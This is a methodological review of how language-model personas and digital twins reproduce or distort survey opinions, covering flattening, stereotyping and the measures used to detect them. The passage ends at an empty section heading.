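Always giving the true average answer for each profile would produce a correlation of 0.44 with real people's answers. The models, given the same profiles, reached only 0.28 and 0.26. Much of their error therefore comes from using the facts in the persona badly, on top of the error that no one could avoid without knowing more about the person.

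Asking the model the same question again with the same persona helps little, because the variation among its repeated answers was only 12% of the variation among people that the persona doesn't explain.

### When attributes overlap

Dividing the explained variation between attributes is difficult when they are correlated, as party and ideology are. Suppose each alone explains 30% of the variation in answers, and the two together explain 40%. Party adds 30 percentage points if the researcher enters it first, but only 10 if ideology is already included. A Shapley decomposition averages each attribute's contribution over every possible order, which gives party and ideology 20 points each.

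Using this method, Suchecki and Florès found that personal values accounted for about a third of the explained variation among people, but more than half in Gemini and about seven tenths in GPT-5-mini. The attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to explain the most variation.

When they then removed the strongest attribute from the prompt, the one that had ranked second became the strongest on 13 of the 15 questions. Removing the three strongest cut the variation explained by the persona by about half. A company that deletes party from its personas to prevent partisan stereotypes may therefore find that the model relies on religion or region instead.

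A demographic label can also imply traits it doesn't state. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, point out that "65 years old" may suggest retirement, poorer health and a lower income. If the prompt leaves these out, the model can infer them from the age. A large weight on age may then reflect a wrong guess about income. Adding the person's real income to the prompt would be one way to check this.

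### Rare groups and reordered facts

Shor and colleagues tested rare combinations of persona traits with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI has long since replaced. For each group, they compared the percentage supporting each policy in the survey with the percentage in the model's answers.

| | People in the survey | Average error | Right about the majority view |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 points | 27 of 30 issues |
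| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 points | 27 of 30 issues |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 points | 25 of 30 issues |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 points | 15 of 30 issues |

They conclude that accuracy falls substantially for rarer groups, using Black Republicans as their example. This holds for identifying the group's majority view, where the model did no better than chance. But its average error was slightly smaller for Black Republicans than for White Republicans.

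Both results are possible because the majority view is easier to get wrong when a group is closely divided. If 85% of a group support a policy and the model gives 58%, it is 27 points too low but still has the right majority. The same error on a policy with 55% support gives 28%, which is the wrong majority. The survey included only 121 Black Republicans, so it is typically off by four or five points on a close question and may also have the wrong majority on some issues.

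The table is better evidence that the models are less accurate for Republicans in general. Every model in the draft had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average error for the whole sample was 10.3 points, smaller than its error for Democrats, independents or Republicans separately, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

The draft also reports that the order of the facts in the persona affected the model's answers. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the profiles of 200 participants in 100 random orders, with the same facts and wording each time. Support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. On 13 of the 30 issues, the highest and lowest results were at least 10 percentage points apart.

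Those ranges compare the two most extreme runs out of 100. The standard deviation between runs was between 1.3 and 4.0 points, so a researcher who picked one order would usually get a result within a few points of the average. Some of the spread may come from the model's random choice of tokens, and repeated runs of a single order would show how much. Even so, a few points is enough to hide many real group differences, and prompt format and names add further variation.

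### Looking inside the model

When a model gives nearly the same answer for two personas, it may lack information about the groups, or it may have the information but not use it. The answers alone can't show which. This matters for fixing the problem, because a model that already has the information may need only a better way of getting it out.

In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) investigated which parts of a persona a model relies on by testing Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023. The study used Pew surveys of Americans and 169 groups defined by two attributes each, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29.

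The method compares the distances between groups in surveys with the distances between them in the model. Robbani first measured how far apart each pair of groups was in the surveys, averaged over many questions. Robbani then gave the model a description of each group and recorded the numbers it computed at more than a thousand internal locations. At each location, the distance between two groups' numbers measures how differently the model represents them. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances is high if the pairs that are far apart in the surveys are also far apart in the model.

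Most of the locations were attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Mistral-7B has 1,024 of them, so the best one will score well partly by luck. Robbani therefore also chose heads using some prompts or groups and scored them on others. The correlation was then about 0.6 for groups defined by age and party or by education and income, but only 0.2 to 0.3 for race and religion. For most types of group, Mistral-7B represents fairly well which groups have similar opinions.

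That picture hardly affected its answers. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the predicted answers by less than 2% of their total error, and the changes didn't reliably bring them closer to the new group's views. On one question, people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 points, but swapping the personas moved the model's answers by only 1.7 points. A version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions was nearly as unresponsive, with changes equal to 3.9% of its error.

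Robbani also used activation patching. While the model processes a prompt about one group, the researcher replaces some of its internal numbers with those from a prompt about another group. If the answer then moves towards the other group's views, those numbers influence the answer. Robbani patched one layer at a time. The only effect that remained significant after correction for multiple tests was for race combined with political ideology, where the model's internal picture was among the least accurate. So the accuracy of the picture didn't predict whether the model used it. But the model may store the same information in several layers, in which case changing just one would have little effect.

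Robbani trained a simple predictor to read the information from inside the model instead of using the model's answers. For groups defined by age and party, this cut the average distance from the survey results from 0.300 to 0.211. Simply averaging other groups' real answers to the same question did better, cutting it to 0.133. The predictor was also almost useless at ranking the groups on any particular question. The information inside the model correctly reflects which groups are similar across hundreds of questions, but it is too imprecise to show which groups agree with a particular statement.

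Robbani ran the patching only on Mistral-7B, and the result that personas barely matter clearly doesn't apply to every model. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini depend far too much on the persona. The personas given to those two models also included values, which are more direct clues to an opinion than race and religion.

### Do values work better than demographics?

Demographic labels may contain little information about people's opinions. *RealCompanion* (2026) cites a finding by Venkit and colleagues that demographic attributes explain only about 1.5% of the variation in how similarly two people respond. One possible remedy is to give the model more details about the person.

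In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues built personas from values instead of demographics. They took real participants' answers to World Values Survey questions on topics such as religion, authority and family, and turned each into a short description. Twelve models, including versions of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, then answered other survey questions as those participants. The researchers averaged the models' answers for each of ten countries and compared the results with the real national averages.

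Value personas had lower errors than demographic ones for most combinations of model and country. The improvement was largest for countries such as Ghana, which the models otherwise represented poorly. Adding nationality made a large difference to demographic personas but only a modest one to value personas, presumably because the values already conveyed much of what the models would have guessed from the country.

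This suggests that much of the error with demographic labels arises when the model infers values from the label. A model given only the description of a 40-year-old Ghanaian woman has to infer how religious she is, and may be wrong. But the comparison favours value personas, because they add real survey data on each country's opinions to the prompt. A researcher can build them only after surveying the population. The study also compared national averages, so it can't show whether value personas would put men and women, or rich and poor people, in the right order within a country.

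Models can also use values as a shortcut, and in the European data they overused values more than any other kind of attribute. Replacing "woman, 40" with "believes that obedience matters" may give a better average but still produce 100 simulated people who value obedience and agree about everything else.

### Twins built from a person's own answers

Digital twins can use far more information about each person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from participants' answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and demographics. The same people then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from trust in hiring algorithms to willingness to share news articles. The main tests used GPT-4.1.

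| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. The difference in accuracy between the last two rows was not statistically significant, but the improvement in correlation was, so the extra answers helped rank people without bringing the twins much closer to them. For example, if two people answer 2 and 4, demographic personas might both answer 3, while full twins answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off in both cases, but only the full twins show which person scored higher.

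Peng and colleagues also compared the full twins with the demographic personas. The average distance between the two was 0.132, compared with 0.252 between the full twins and the real people. They interpret this as a sign of stereotyping, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. People's answers contain a lot of variation that no model could predict, so two sensible predictions will usually be closer to each other than either is to a real answer. The nearly equal accuracy of the full twins and the demographic personas is stronger evidence that hundreds of extra answers added little beyond the demographics.

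*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger improvement. This is the project that simulated 1,052 Americans and scored the results against the participants' own consistency. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life story and views on society. The first version, in 2024, became well known for a relative score of 85%. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and compares several kinds of information on questions from the General Social Survey.

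| What the model received | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always the sample's most common answer, no model) | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Dividing by people's consistency raises any method's score. By that measure, always giving the most common answer would score 75%. Interviews and survey answers still produced a clear gain, while demographics did barely better than ignoring the person.

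Demographic personas still did worse after fine-tuning. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on other participants' answers to the same questions, it reached 62.2% with demographics and 75.2% with interviews and survey answers. Most of the error about individuals therefore seems to come from what the demographic labels leave out, since even a model trained on real answers could predict little from them.

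But the labels also distorted the answers by exaggerating their link with political ideology. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 among real people, 0.57 in the demographic simulations, and 0.38 in the simulations with interviews and survey answers. More information about the person thus removed about 60% of the excess correlation.

The researchers also tested for stereotyping by checking whether each simulation agreed more often with the real person or with a simulation given only that person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. Simulations based on short self-descriptions agreed more often with the demographic version, by 15.6 percentage points, while those based on interviews and survey answers agreed more often with the real person, by 3.6 points. This is the best evidence that richer descriptions can make a model rely less on stereotypes.

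### Relevant information and the form of the question

The studies by Park's and Peng's teams differ in how closely the information about participants matched the questions. In Park's study, the interviews directly answered about one in ten survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Peng's team tested people on new tasks that often had little to do with the original 500 questions. Park's team also found no improvement in economic games, where participants chose how to share real money and their interviews contained little information about how they would choose.

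The relevance of the details in a persona matters more than their number. Zhang and Ma tested this more directly by varying the information they gave to twins answering a personality questionnaire. Twins given only demographics tracked people's answers less well than twins given full information, but a smaller set of answers closely related to personality worked almost as well as the full set. When Park's team removed a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

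Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports a less favourable test by Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. Prolific's researchers surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer topics and also interviewed them. Simulating each participant from demographics produced about three times as much error in the overall distribution of answers as asking the model for that distribution directly. The personas tended to give the most common, stereotyped answers. Adding interview transcripts halved the loss of variety in the answers but still didn't do better than asking directly.

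This is compatible with the results of Park's team, who mainly measured how well simulations matched individuals. Interviews and survey answers also roughly halved the error on their measure of distance between distributions, from 0.31 to 0.16 steps along the answer scale. They didn't compare this with asking for the distribution directly, and a method better than demographic personas can still be worse than using no personas.

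Prolific's researchers reduced the error by another 35 to 48% by asking each persona for probabilities instead of a single answer, so part of the error attributed to demographic labels came from making every persona choose one option. The method that reproduced the distribution of answers worst was also among the best at identifying the most popular answer. A client who checked only the most popular answer could therefore have picked the personas that misrepresented people most.

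## Testing whether the answer resembles members of the group or outsiders' ideas of them

A persona-conditioned answer can differ from what members of a group say without being a stereotype. To test whether it leans towards one, researchers can collect outsiders' ideas of the group by asking people outside it to answer as though they belonged to it. They can then check whether the model's answers are closer to these imitations or to what members wrote about themselves.

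Wang and colleagues use autism to show why this distinction matters. Relatives and carers may push for medical treatment, while autistic people often prefer accommodations and less stigma. A charity that consulted an autistic persona whose answers resembled the relatives' views could fund what the relatives want.

### Members' answers and outsiders' imitations

Wang's team tested 16 identities in the United States, covering race, gender, age, disability and combinations of race and gender. For each identity, they recruited 100 members to answer for themselves and 100 outsiders to answer as if they were members, 3,200 people in all. In July and August 2023, they collected 100 answers per identity and question from each of four models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B. All four are now several generations old. The prompt was "Speak from the perspective of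 [identity] living in America."

The questions followed the four reasons for putting an identity in a prompt. For questions that only a member can answer, the researchers asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. For questions where identity is relevant, they started with seven political topics from the Cooperative Election Study and, for each type of identity, picked the two where answers depended most on that identity. For disability, these were immigration and climate change, so they asked a persona with impaired vision about the border.

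The two annotation tasks were judging whether messages were toxic and rewording gloomy posts positively. The researchers compared answers by race for the first and by gender for the second. The last reason for using personas is to get a wider range of reactions, so there they compared different kinds of persona with each other instead of with people.

### How to tell which set is closer

The researchers first removed identity words, such as "woman" or "Black person", from the answers. Otherwise two texts could look alike just because both began "As a woman".

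They then used Sentence-BERT, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If a and b are the lists for two texts, the cosine distance between them is

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

This is 0 when the lists point in the same direction, and it grows as they diverge.

For each model answer, the researchers found the closest answer from a member and the closest from an outsider. Suppose a model answer is 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60 away from three members' answers, and 0.25, 0.50 and 0.70 away from three outsiders' answers. The closest single answer is an outsider's, although the model answer is closer to the members' answers on average (0.45, compared with 0.48 for the outsiders').

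Because the choice of measure can change the result, Wang's team used six. Four compare the texts by nearest neighbour or average distance, calculated either with Sentence-BERT or from the words and two-word phrases the texts share. The other two compare ratings on a five-point scale, such as how challenging an answer makes life in America seem. Participants rated their own answers, and GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers.

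Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread, then shows whether the difference in distance is larger than chance would explain:

t = (average distance to members − average distance to outsiders) / √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of distances, and n is the number of model answers. If the average distances are 0.34 and 0.32, both standard deviations are 0.05 and n is 100, then t is 0.02/0.0071, or 2.8. A t above about 2 counts as significant, so the model would be significantly closer to outsiders even though the two averages are nearly the same.

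### Which personas resembled outsiders

Each question has 24 comparisons, one for each combination of six measures and four models. On what life is like as a member of the group, the model's answers were significantly closer to outsiders' answers than to members' in 23 of 24 comparisons for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. On the two political questions, which together have 48 comparisons, the counts were 32 for a non-binary person, 27 each for a person with impaired vision and a member of Generation Z, and 26 for a woman, but only 15 for a White person. The remaining comparisons include unclear results and any in which the model's answers were closer to members'.

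The 24 comparisons are not separate confirmations, because the six measures overlap and every comparison for a persona on a given question uses the same 200 people. If the 100 White participants happened to be unusual, all 24 comparisons could be skewed in the same direction.

The t-test doesn't allow for this, because it treats the model's answers as the sample and the human answers as fixed. In the example above, generating 1,000 model answers instead of 100 would raise t from 2.8 to 8.9 without adding any information about people. Recruiting a second set of members and outsiders would be a much better check.

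On the annotation tasks, the models' answers did not tend to resemble outsiders' answers more than members'. This is only weak evidence that personas represent groups well on those tasks, because that is where members' and outsiders' answers differed least. When the two groups give similar answers, a model's answers can't be much closer to one group's than to the other's.

The same problem affects many of the other results, because Wang's team often found no significant difference between members' and outsiders' answers. The differences were clearer for Black people and Black women, so the test had its best chance of detecting a resemblance to outsiders with those personas. Yet they were not among the personas that most often resembled outsiders.

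### Opinion or style

Members often answered with personal anecdotes, at least when asked what it is like to be non-binary. Outsiders have no such anecdotes and may write more generally, as language models also tend to do. Text measures could then rate the model's answers as closer to the outsiders' because of their similar style, even if members, outsiders and the model all express the same opinion.

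Each question has 24 comparisons, of which 16 use the text and 8 use the five-point scale. The White persona's 23 must therefore include at least 7 scale comparisons, so writing style alone can't explain that result. The non-binary persona's 16, and its 32 on the political questions, could all come from text comparisons, so the published totals don't show whether the model's answers matched outsiders' opinions or only their writing style.

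Average distance can also mislead when one group's answers vary more than the other's. For example, if members' answers fall at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a line and five outsiders' answers all fall at 3, a model that always answers 3 matches the members' average. But its average distance is 1.2 from the members and 0 from the outsiders, so it wrongly seems to resemble the outsiders more. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this error in this case because one member is also at 3.

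### Crowdworkers as the voice of a group

The group members in this study took online surveys for $12 an hour and may not be typical of their group. People could also interpret the group labels differently. The study's definition of "impaired vision" included color-blind people, who have little reason to mention their eyesight when discussing immigration, but an outsider who reads the label may picture someone who is blind. If the model also associates the label with blindness, its answers will resemble the outsiders' partly because of how the researchers defined the group.

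Some participants also seem to have used a chatbot to write their answers. For four identities, one of the researchers read the answers about life as a member of the group and marked those that looked machine-written.

| Identity | Members, out of 100 | Outsiders, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binary person | 2 | 6 |
| Woman | 0 | 8 |
| Man | 5 | 0 |
| Millennial | 7 | 4 |

The researchers found no reliable way to filter out these answers and left them in. Six answers hardly change an average distance, but they can matter a lot for nearest neighbours, because the outsider answer closest to a model's answer may have been written by another model. For non-binary people and women, this would push the result towards the one the researchers reported. The researchers did not label the answers for White people or people with impaired vision.

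Researchers can also compare models' answers with what members of a group already write to each other. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) compared about 1,250 Reddit posts by disabled people with posts that three models wrote as disabled people. A sentiment program rated 53% of the real posts as negative, but at least 96% of each model's posts as positive. Part of the gap may come from the task, since the models had to introduce themselves on social media, while people often go to a forum because something is wrong. The study also had no posts by outsiders imitating disabled people, so it can't show whether the cheerfulness reflects outsiders' ideas of disability or just the way these models write.

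### Variety, temperature and names

The most consistent result in Wang's study was flattening, meaning that the models' answers varied less than group members' answers did. This held for all four models on every question, by nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points on the scale. When answering as non-binary people, the models often described how hard it is when others ignore their pronouns. Non-binary participants gave more complicated answers, and one used both "he" and "they". Lutz and colleagues later also found that non-binary personas produced particularly uniform self-descriptions.

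Wang's team tried to make GPT-4's answers more varied by raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 and 1.4. The answers matched people's in the number of unusual words and phrases only at 1.4, where the text broke down into nonsense, and they still fell short on the other three measures.

They attribute flattening to the way models learn, arguing that training rewards the more likely answer. This is doubtful as an explanation of basic training on text. Suppose 70% of a group would say yes and a model gives "yes" a probability q. Its average training error is

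−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

If 70% of a group gives the majority answer, a model's average log loss is 0.61 when it assigns that answer a probability of 0.7 and 1.39 when it assigns 0.99, so the training penalises a model that always gives the majority answer. Later training is a likelier cause of such uniform answers. All four models had received some, including Wizard Vicuna, which learned from example answers with the moralising removed. The researchers suspected alignment training for the GPT models.

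To make the answers less like outsiders' ideas of the group, they replaced the group label with a name, such as Darnell Pierre for a Black man or Emily Miller for a White woman. This often brought the Black personas' answers closer to those of group members, though not always, as with Black men in Llama 2. Names helped White personas less. The name prompt also added an instruction to "speak exactly like" the person, which may account for some of the improvement. Other studies have found that models don't always recognise the group a name is meant to suggest.

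Demographic labels were unnecessary if the aim was only to get a wider range of answers. Wang's team also tried personality types, astrology signs, political leanings and short invented life descriptions ("i have a cat named george"). In every model, at least one of these produced as wide a range of answers as race, gender, age or disability did.

### Who writes the text about a group

Wang's team argue that the answers resemble outsiders' ideas of a group because of who wrote the training text. Web text is rarely labelled with its author's race, gender or disability, and text that names a group may well have been written by an outsider. When a prompt names a group, as in "a non-binary person", the model continues it with what people write about non-binary people, much of it written by others.

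*Large Language Models Cannot Replace Human Participants*, an earlier workshop paper by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), makes exceptions for autobiographical writing and for texts whose author's name suggests a group. The second exception is the reason for trying names.

There is some evidence that belonging to a group affects what people write about it. *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?* (2026) studied 6,237 Reddit comments that tell a story, looking for "counter-stories" that challenge a racial stereotype. The odds of a comment being a counter-story were 1.8 times as high when the writer belonged to the targeted group. If 20% of outsiders' comments were counter-stories, 31% of members' comments would be. Even in forums for disabled people, Bombieri's team had to filter out posts by relatives, doctors and scientists.

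It is less clear that authorship explains which personas resembled outsiders. Wang's team suggest that White people seldom mention their race because they see it as the norm, while others often write about non-binary people and people with impaired vision. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. Outsiders also write a lot about Black people, whose personas did not stand out in the same way. Perhaps Black people write more about being Black than White people do about being White. Testing this would require measuring how much of the text that names each group was written by its members.

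*AboutMe* (2024) pairs web pages with the "About" pages on which their creators describe themselves, and uses this dataset to study how filters change training data. A researcher could also use the dataset to estimate, for part of the web, how often pages that mention blindness come from blind people.

A model's answers could also resemble outsiders' ideas for other reasons. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites research in which models with later training predicted opinions much worse than base models did. If that training teaches a model to give careful, general answers, they may resemble an outsider's careful guess even if the model didn't learn them from outsiders' writing. But later training probably doesn't fully explain errors about groups, because Zhou's team found that base models got the direction of group differences wrong about as often as models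 with later training.

Models may also describe what people expect of each other. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) discusses a study of risky decisions in which models' choices were closer to how people expected others to behave than to how anyone actually behaved. If so, the important distinction would be between people speaking for themselves and people predicting others, regardless of which group they belong to.

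### Members hold stereotypes of their own group

Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, asked 2,212 Americans about moral concerns such as fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. People answered either for themselves or as a typical liberal or conservative would. Participants across the political spectrum correctly judged the direction of the real differences between liberals and conservatives but exaggerated their size.

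Wang's comparison confounds group membership with task, because members answered for themselves while outsiders answered for someone else. Suppose members rate the importance of loyalty at 3 for themselves but at 4 for a typical member, and outsiders also say 4. A model that answers 4 will look like an outsider, though its answer matches members' view of their own group equally well. To separate the effects of membership and task, a study would also need to ask members to describe a typical member.

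### What people see, and what they think others see

In their study of ambiguous images, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg separated first-order answers, which describe what someone sees in an image, from second-order answers, which describe what that person thinks members of a group would see. Zhao and colleagues used 4 Rorschach inkblots and 8 pieces of abstract art because these images have no agreed meaning, so a model can't just repeat what people usually write about them.

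For the first-order answers, 300 people each looked at four of the images and named three objects, three concepts and a feeling for each image. They then gave their gender and political party, and said whether they were extroverts or introverts, city or country people, and morning or night people. For the second-order answers, another 300 people for each of these five pairs of groups predicted what both groups would see. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B did the same tasks, giving first-order answers under prompts such as "You are a Republican".

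A model then guessed the group from the words alone, as in the party results described earlier. These are the percentages of correct guesses by GPT-4o mini for all five pairs.

| | People, for themselves | People, predicting | GPT-4o mini, as persona | GPT-4o mini, predicting | Llama, as persona | Llama, predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 49.3 | 65.0 | 50.5 | 90.4 | 64.0 | 79.3 |
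| Gender | 53.8 | 74.8 | 50.9 | 84.9 | 59.9 | 90.4 |
| Extrovert or introvert | 60.0 | 77.1 | 77.3 | 99.9 | 80.9 | 97.2 |
| City or country | 50.8 | 74.9 | 55.6 | 95.4 | 72.9 | 95.0 |
| Morning or night | 51.9 | 78.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 65.0 | 85.7 |

The researchers repeated this with Llama doing the guessing. Across both runs, the guesses were right for 46 to 60% of people's first-order answers, 57 to 79% of people's predictions, and 71 to 99.9% of the models' predictions.

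The persona columns matter most for synthetic respondents, which are supposed to give first-order answers. GPT-4o mini's persona answers were sorted by party, gender, and city or country with accuracy close to chance. So a persona prompt doesn't always produce a stereotype, even in a model that produces extreme ones when asked to predict what a group would see. For personality, however, 77 to 84% of the models' persona answers were sorted correctly.

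The wording of a prompt could therefore matter a lot, because "You are a Republican" calls for a first-order answer, while "How would a Republican answer?" calls for a second-order one. The large exaggeration that *When Synthetic Users Fail* found on some survey questions might depend partly on which kind of answer the prompt calls for. A researcher could test this by giving the same models both versions of each question.

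### The same score for different reasons

GPT-4o mini's persona answers and people's own answers were both hard to sort by group. People saw such different things that knowing their group did little to help predict their answers, while the model gave similar answers whichever group its persona belonged to.

Zhao's team measured this variety with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of answers that use a particular word. If everyone sees a butterfly, H is 0. If 32 different answers are equally common, H is 5 bits. When two groups share the same mix of answers, nobody can tell them apart, whether H is 0 or 5. Both models had lower entropy than people in every condition, so even where the personas weren't stereotyped, they represented the variety within each group badly.

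The researchers then put each participant's real answers to three images in the prompt and asked GPT-4o mini what the same person would see in the fourth. Its answers were more varied than those it gave with personas, but still less varied than people's. The paper's abstract calls this method fine-tuning and concludes that the model continued to hallucinate stereotypes, but the methods section describes only a prompt, with no further training.

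The model's answers were also almost as similar between groups as within them, which is roughly true of people's answers too. This experiment is therefore evidence of flattening. It doesn't show that hallucinated stereotypes survive fine-tuning, because the model was answering as individuals and its answers differed little between groups.

### A false hint about group differences

Before making their predictions, participants read a false claim that research had found statistically significant differences between the two groups' responses to images. The researchers included the claim to see how expecting a difference affects people, and it probably raised the human figures of 57 to 79%. According to the paper, the models received the same second-order prompts, so the claim may have raised their figures too.

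The two tasks therefore differ in two ways, since only the second-order task came with the hint. Asking for both groups' answers also encourages contrast between them. The comparison between people and models is more reliable because both worked under the same conditions. The models' predictions were nearly always easier to sort than people's. Running the second-order task without the hint would show how much of the rise in each case comes from prediction alone.

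Using a language model to guess the group is another weakness, because it can only detect differences that match the associations it has learned about Republicans or introverts. Human answers could differ in some other way, and the model would still guess correctly only 50% of the time. Using two models helps only if they don't share stereotypes. It would have been better to train a simple classifier on part of the human answers and test it on the rest.

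### Evidence from newer models

Second-order stereotypes also appear in newer models than the two that Zhao's team tested. *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement* (2026) gave models biased texts and asked what kind of person would find each one acceptable. The texts didn't contain enough information to tell, so the right answer was "unknown". For texts biased against women, the models answered "men" 55% of the time. GPT-5.1 named White people in 57.8% of its responses and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11.4%, so the problem varies greatly between models of about the same age.

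Second-order errors also occur in more ordinary tasks. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of the moral norms of 48 countries with survey answers from 90,802 people. The models were more accurate for Western societies and stereotyped non-Western ones, especially in the Middle East.

Researchers can also instruct a model to answer as a member of a group and then as an outsider. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) did this for Straattaal, a way of speaking Dutch that developed among young people of different ethnic backgrounds. One model gave non-stereotypical ratings of Straattaal when answering as someone who uses it, and neutral ratings otherwise. The other models' ratings were strongly stereotypical overall, most of all on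 social class. A model that gives the same answers under both instructions is probably not separating members' views from outsiders'. If the answers differ, researchers still need responses from real members to tell whether the model's answers are accurate.

Party members' views of each other are a harder test, because a model has to answer as a member while also predicting other people. In *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), Republican and Democratic personas read briefing material and then answered questions about one of the parties. On questions about the opposing party, GPT-5.1's personas changed their views in the opposite direction from real people. On questions about their own party, they changed their views in the right direction but too much. Gemini's personas were close to real people on the opposing party but moved in the wrong direction on their own. The paper attributes both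 patterns to stereotypes of partisans, one that they are hostile to opponents and the other that they favour their own side.

Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, tried to make personas answer more like members of the group. They used a Pew survey in which Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. For each party, they measured the gap between its own members' ratings and its opponents' ratings. Among people, the gaps were about 1.6 points. Mistral Small, an open base model, produced gaps of only 0.05 and 0.12 when the persona was a list of demographic facts. The gaps rose to 1.02 and 1.07 when the persona was a long life story that a model had written as an interview.

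This is an improvement, but the personas still understated how differently the parties see each other. GPT-4o came closer, at 1.26 and 1.49, using a different method in which the model first analyses the life story. But its answers varied so little that the gaps, relative to their spread, were more than 60% larger than among people. The results show that long life stories bring a persona closer to members. Kang's team didn't collect imitations by outsiders, though, so we can't tell whether the remaining errors resemble an outsider's.

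## Detecting stereotypes in free-text answers

Models can do well on multiple-choice tests for stereotypes and still write stereotyped text. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne et al., 2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ, a standard question-answering test for social bias. Yet all 23 recent models in the study produced harmful associations when they wrote short stories.

Researchers who sorted free-text answers into categories, such as for and against immigration, would miss stereotypes like the visually impaired persona's remark about the border. They could instead keep the text and compare whole sets of answers. Some methods compare the words, and others compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that models such as Sentence-BERT produce to represent text.

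### How to find marked words

Linguists call a word form marked if it has something added, such as the "s" in most English plurals. Social groups can be marked in a similar way, since US writers often mention a person's race only if the person isn't White. Marked words are the words that distinguish text about a marked group from text about the group that writers treat as the default.

To find them, a researcher first chooses a reference group, usually White people for race and men for gender, and collects text about both groups using the same prompts. The next step is to compare how often each word appears, with a formula that three political scientists, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, published in 2008:

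δ = ln[(a + p) / (A + P − a − p)] − ln[(b + p) / (B + P − b − p)]

Here a is the word's count in the text about the target group, which has A words in all, and b and B are the same for the reference group. The prior, p, is the word's count in a background text of P words, often the rest of the dataset. Adding it to both counts pulls the estimate towards no difference, and does so most strongly when the word is rare in the two texts. Dividing by the standard error gives a z-score:

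z = δ / √[1/(a + p) + 1/(b + p)]

Finally, the researcher keeps the words with a z-score above 1.96. Suppose the two texts and the background each have 10,000 words.

| Word | Target group | Reference group | Background | δ | z | Marked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heritage | 30 | 5 | 10 | 0.98 | 3.24 | Yes |
| family | 120 | 80 | 100 | 0.20 | 2.02 | Yes |
| kimchi | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.39 | 1.24 | No |
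| the | 520 | 480 | 500 | 0.04 | 0.94 | No |

For "heritage", δ is ln(40/19,960) − ln(15/19,985), or 0.98. The standard error is √(1/40 + 1/15), or 0.30, so z is 3.24. "Kimchi" has the largest δ, but three uses are too few to rule out chance.

The z-score depends on the amount of text as well as the size of the difference. With ten times as much text and the same word proportions, every z-score would be about 3.2 times as high, and even "the" would count as a marked word, with a z-score of 3.0. A researcher who generates enough text can therefore find marked words in almost any comparison, so it helps to also report how much more often each word appears.

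The z-score also depends on the background. If the background had 100,000 words, 100 of them "heritage", the z-score for "heritage" would fall to 1.63 and the word would drop off the list. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), which studies how models word their feedback on students' essays, uses the two texts under comparison as the background and also requires a word to occur at least 30 times. With that background, "heritage" in the example would have a z-score of 2.42. Lists from studies with different backgrounds are therefore not directly comparable.

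### Favourable words that still stereotype

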